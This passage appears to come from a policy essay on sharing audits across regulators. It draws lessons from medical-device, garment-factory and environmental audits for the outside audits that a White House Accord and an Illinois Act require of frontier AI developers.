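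There is less evidence on safety. The pilot tested whether regulators could rely on one another's audits and did not test whether fewer devices failed. A researcher could test this better by comparing factories that joined because of Canada's 2019 deadline with factories that had already joined. Recalls would be a poor measure on their own, because a better audit could increase them at first by uncovering old faults. Injuries from manufacturing faults would be closer to what the audits are meant to prevent.

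The medical-device comparison holds best for AI companies' procedures, such as who can approve a release or how staff handle an incident report. Medical-device regulators could share an audit because they already had similar rules and a common standard. Their rules have since moved closer, with the United States adopting most of ISO 13485 in February 2026. AI has no equally settled standard for testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon, so two competent auditors could examine the same model and disagree.

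### When a joint audit raises compliance

Clothing brands face a similar problem when several of them buy from one factory. Felipe Caro, Prashant Chintapalli and colleagues compared three arrangements in *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty* (2018). With independent audits, each brand inspects and punishes the factory on its own. With joint audits, the brands pay for one inspection together and all punish the factory if it fails. With shared audits, each brand inspects separately, but they exchange reports and all punish the factory if it fails any inspection.

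In a mathematical model of brands auditing a factory, joint audits lead to higher compliance than independent ones when the price the brands pay is fixed. The brands' profits rise and the factory's fall. Shared audits have similar effects under narrower conditions.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what this depends on. A factory can save $30,000 a year by neglecting its fire exits. It supplies two brands, and losing either would cost it $100,000 in profit. Each brand has the budget for a 10% chance of auditing the factory each year, and an audit always finds the problem except where noted in the table. The factory repairs the exits only if the expected loss from neglecting them is more than $30,000.

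| Arrangement | Chance that an audit finds the problem | Loss if it does | Expected loss | Does the factory repair the exits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | 10% for each brand | $100,000 for each brand | $20,000 | No |
| Joint audits with pooled budgets | 20% | $200,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Shared reports | 19% | $200,000 | $38,000 | Yes |
| Joint audits, but the brands keep the money they save | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 | No |
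| Joint audits, but only one brand leaves | 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Joint audits that miss 40% of problems | 12% | $200,000 | $24,000 | No |

Pooling raises compliance here because the brands spend the savings on more audits and both act on the result. If they halve the number of audits instead, the factory faces the same expected loss as before. Quality matters too: the joint auditor has to catch more than 75% of problems for the repairs to be worthwhile. (Caro and colleagues let the brands choose how much to audit, while this example fixes it.)

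The Social and Labor Convergence Program, which the clothing industry set up in the 2010s, lets brands share an inspection but imposes no collective penalty. A factory answers one long questionnaire about wages, hours and safety. An approved outside firm verifies the answers, and the factory can send the result to as many brands as it likes. The programme gives no score and sets no pass mark, so each brand decides what is acceptable.

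Factories complete several thousand of these verified assessments a year, which shows that competing brands can accept common data, but not that working conditions improved. A shared assessment saves a factory nothing if the brand still sends its own inspector. Caro and colleagues' reasoning suggests that the programme will reduce the cost of audits more reliably than it raises compliance, because a factory with bad results may still keep most of its customers.

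The Bangladesh Accord came closer to their joint audit. More than 200 brands signed this binding agreement with trade unions after the 2013 Rana Plaza building collapse killed over 1,100 people. Its engineers inspected about 1,600 factories, and the brands had to stop buying from any that refused to make repairs. Within about six years, factories had fixed around 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections, a much better record than that of most voluntary schemes. But the brands also faced intense public pressure after the disaster, and there was no similar group of factories without the agreement for comparison, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the collective penalty.

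### One audit for the White House Accord and Illinois

The White House Accord and the Illinois Act both require an outside audit, but neither accepts an audit done under the other. A developer could still hire one auditor to do both audits, as long as the work met the stricter requirement on each point.

| | White House Accord | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | Every year from 2028 |
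| Main question | Do the company's controls work? | Has the company substantially complied with Section 10? |
| Conflicts of interest | Auditor must be independent | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings |
| Who sees the result | A committee of the company's board | The public, the state agency and the Attorney General, with redactions |
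| Penalty for having no audit | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

The two main questions, whether a developer complied and whether its controls work, can have different answers. Suppose a developer's framework promises a biological weapons test before each release. The company runs the test on time and publishes a summary, but the questions are too easy to reveal what the model can do. An auditor checking compliance with the framework might find nothing wrong, while one checking whether the controls work should object. In the opposite case, the test is excellent and the controls work, but the company changes its framework and takes two months to publish the new version, missing Illinois's 30-day deadline.

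For the Accord, a combined audit would have to examine the company's pledge against unintended hacking and its controls on its models, which according to Mascellino cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. The auditor would need to test the models, or at least watch the company's staff test them and check the results, because documents alone aren't enough to assess these commitments.

For Illinois, the same auditor would check that the framework covers the ten topics in the Act and that the company follows it. The auditor would also check the reports that accompany each new model, the regular summaries to the state about risks from models used inside the company, and whether public statements about the framework are true. The audit report must explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have enough authority. It must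 also list the people who took part, their conflicts of interest and their methods, and the lead auditor must sign it.

The Illinois framework duty doesn't begin until January 2028, at the same time as the audit. An Accord audit in 2027 couldn't satisfy the Illinois duty in advance, but it could help the company prepare. The auditor would already know the company's systems, and the company would have a year to fix the problems the audit found.

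The internal team and board committee that the Accord requires could also count towards compliance with the EU Code. The Code's eighth commitment requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management to the board or an equivalent body. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how an internal audit team with direct access to senior management could help fulfil this commitment. The team and committee wouldn't replace the Code's outside evaluators or the Illinois auditor.

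One difficulty with a combined audit is that Illinois makes the report public, and a company may be more open with an auditor who reports only to its board. Illinois allows redactions for trade secrets and security, but a company worried about lawsuits might still prefer separate reports. The auditor could do the testing once and write both reports, which would avoid repeating most of the expensive work.

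The signatories could also make audits easier to combine, since they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. If Congress did so and also required incident reports, the law might qualify under Illinois's recognition clause. One federal audit could then satisfy both governments.

### When one weak auditor fails for everyone

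A bad audit can do more harm when more authorities rely on it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe using certificates from a single German firm, TÜV Rheinland. EU rules required every member state to accept those certificates. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's procedures in visits it announced in advance, and PIP hid the cheap industrial silicone it was using. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

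American inspectors had visited PIP's factory in 2000 and found serious problems in how it made a different type of implant. They didn't uncover the silicone fraud, but their visit shows why a separate inspection can be valuable even when it looks like duplication. The medical-device programme keeps some of this value by letting the American regulator inspect when it suspects a problem.

Suppose that the Accord's six signatories all have the same hidden flaw in their controls, and that each auditor has a 20% chance of missing it. If they hire six different auditors who work independently, there is a 74% chance that at least one misses the flaw, but almost no chance that all six do. If they all hire the same auditor, and it uses the same test everywhere, there is a 20% chance that it misses the flaw at all six companies. The average number of companies with an undetected flaw is 1.2 either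 way. But with six auditors, a company whose auditor misses the flaw can still learn of it from the others, provided that the companies or their auditors share what they find.

The auditor's incentives may matter even more than the number of auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a change in auditors' incentives at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced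 their pollution.

This is stronger evidence than the factory programmes offer, because the random assignment rules out most other explanations. But checking a chimney's emissions is much easier than checking an AI model. A technician can repeat a pollution reading the next day, while a second AI auditor would need access to the model, the right skills and perhaps weeks of work.

The AI audits include few of these protections. Companies choose and pay their own auditors under both instruments. Illinois bans fees that depend on the findings, but an auditor that wants to keep a client still has a reason to be lenient, especially when there are few clients. Illinois also requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but the Act doesn't set up a body to approve them or repeat their tests, whereas medical-device regulators approve and supervise auditing organisations.

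State officials may also struggle to tell from the report whether an audit was weak. The developer keeps an unredacted copy, but the Act entitles the agency and the Attorney General only to a version with permitted redactions. If those redactions cover how the auditor tested for dangerous capabilities, officials may be unable to tell whether the tests were demanding.
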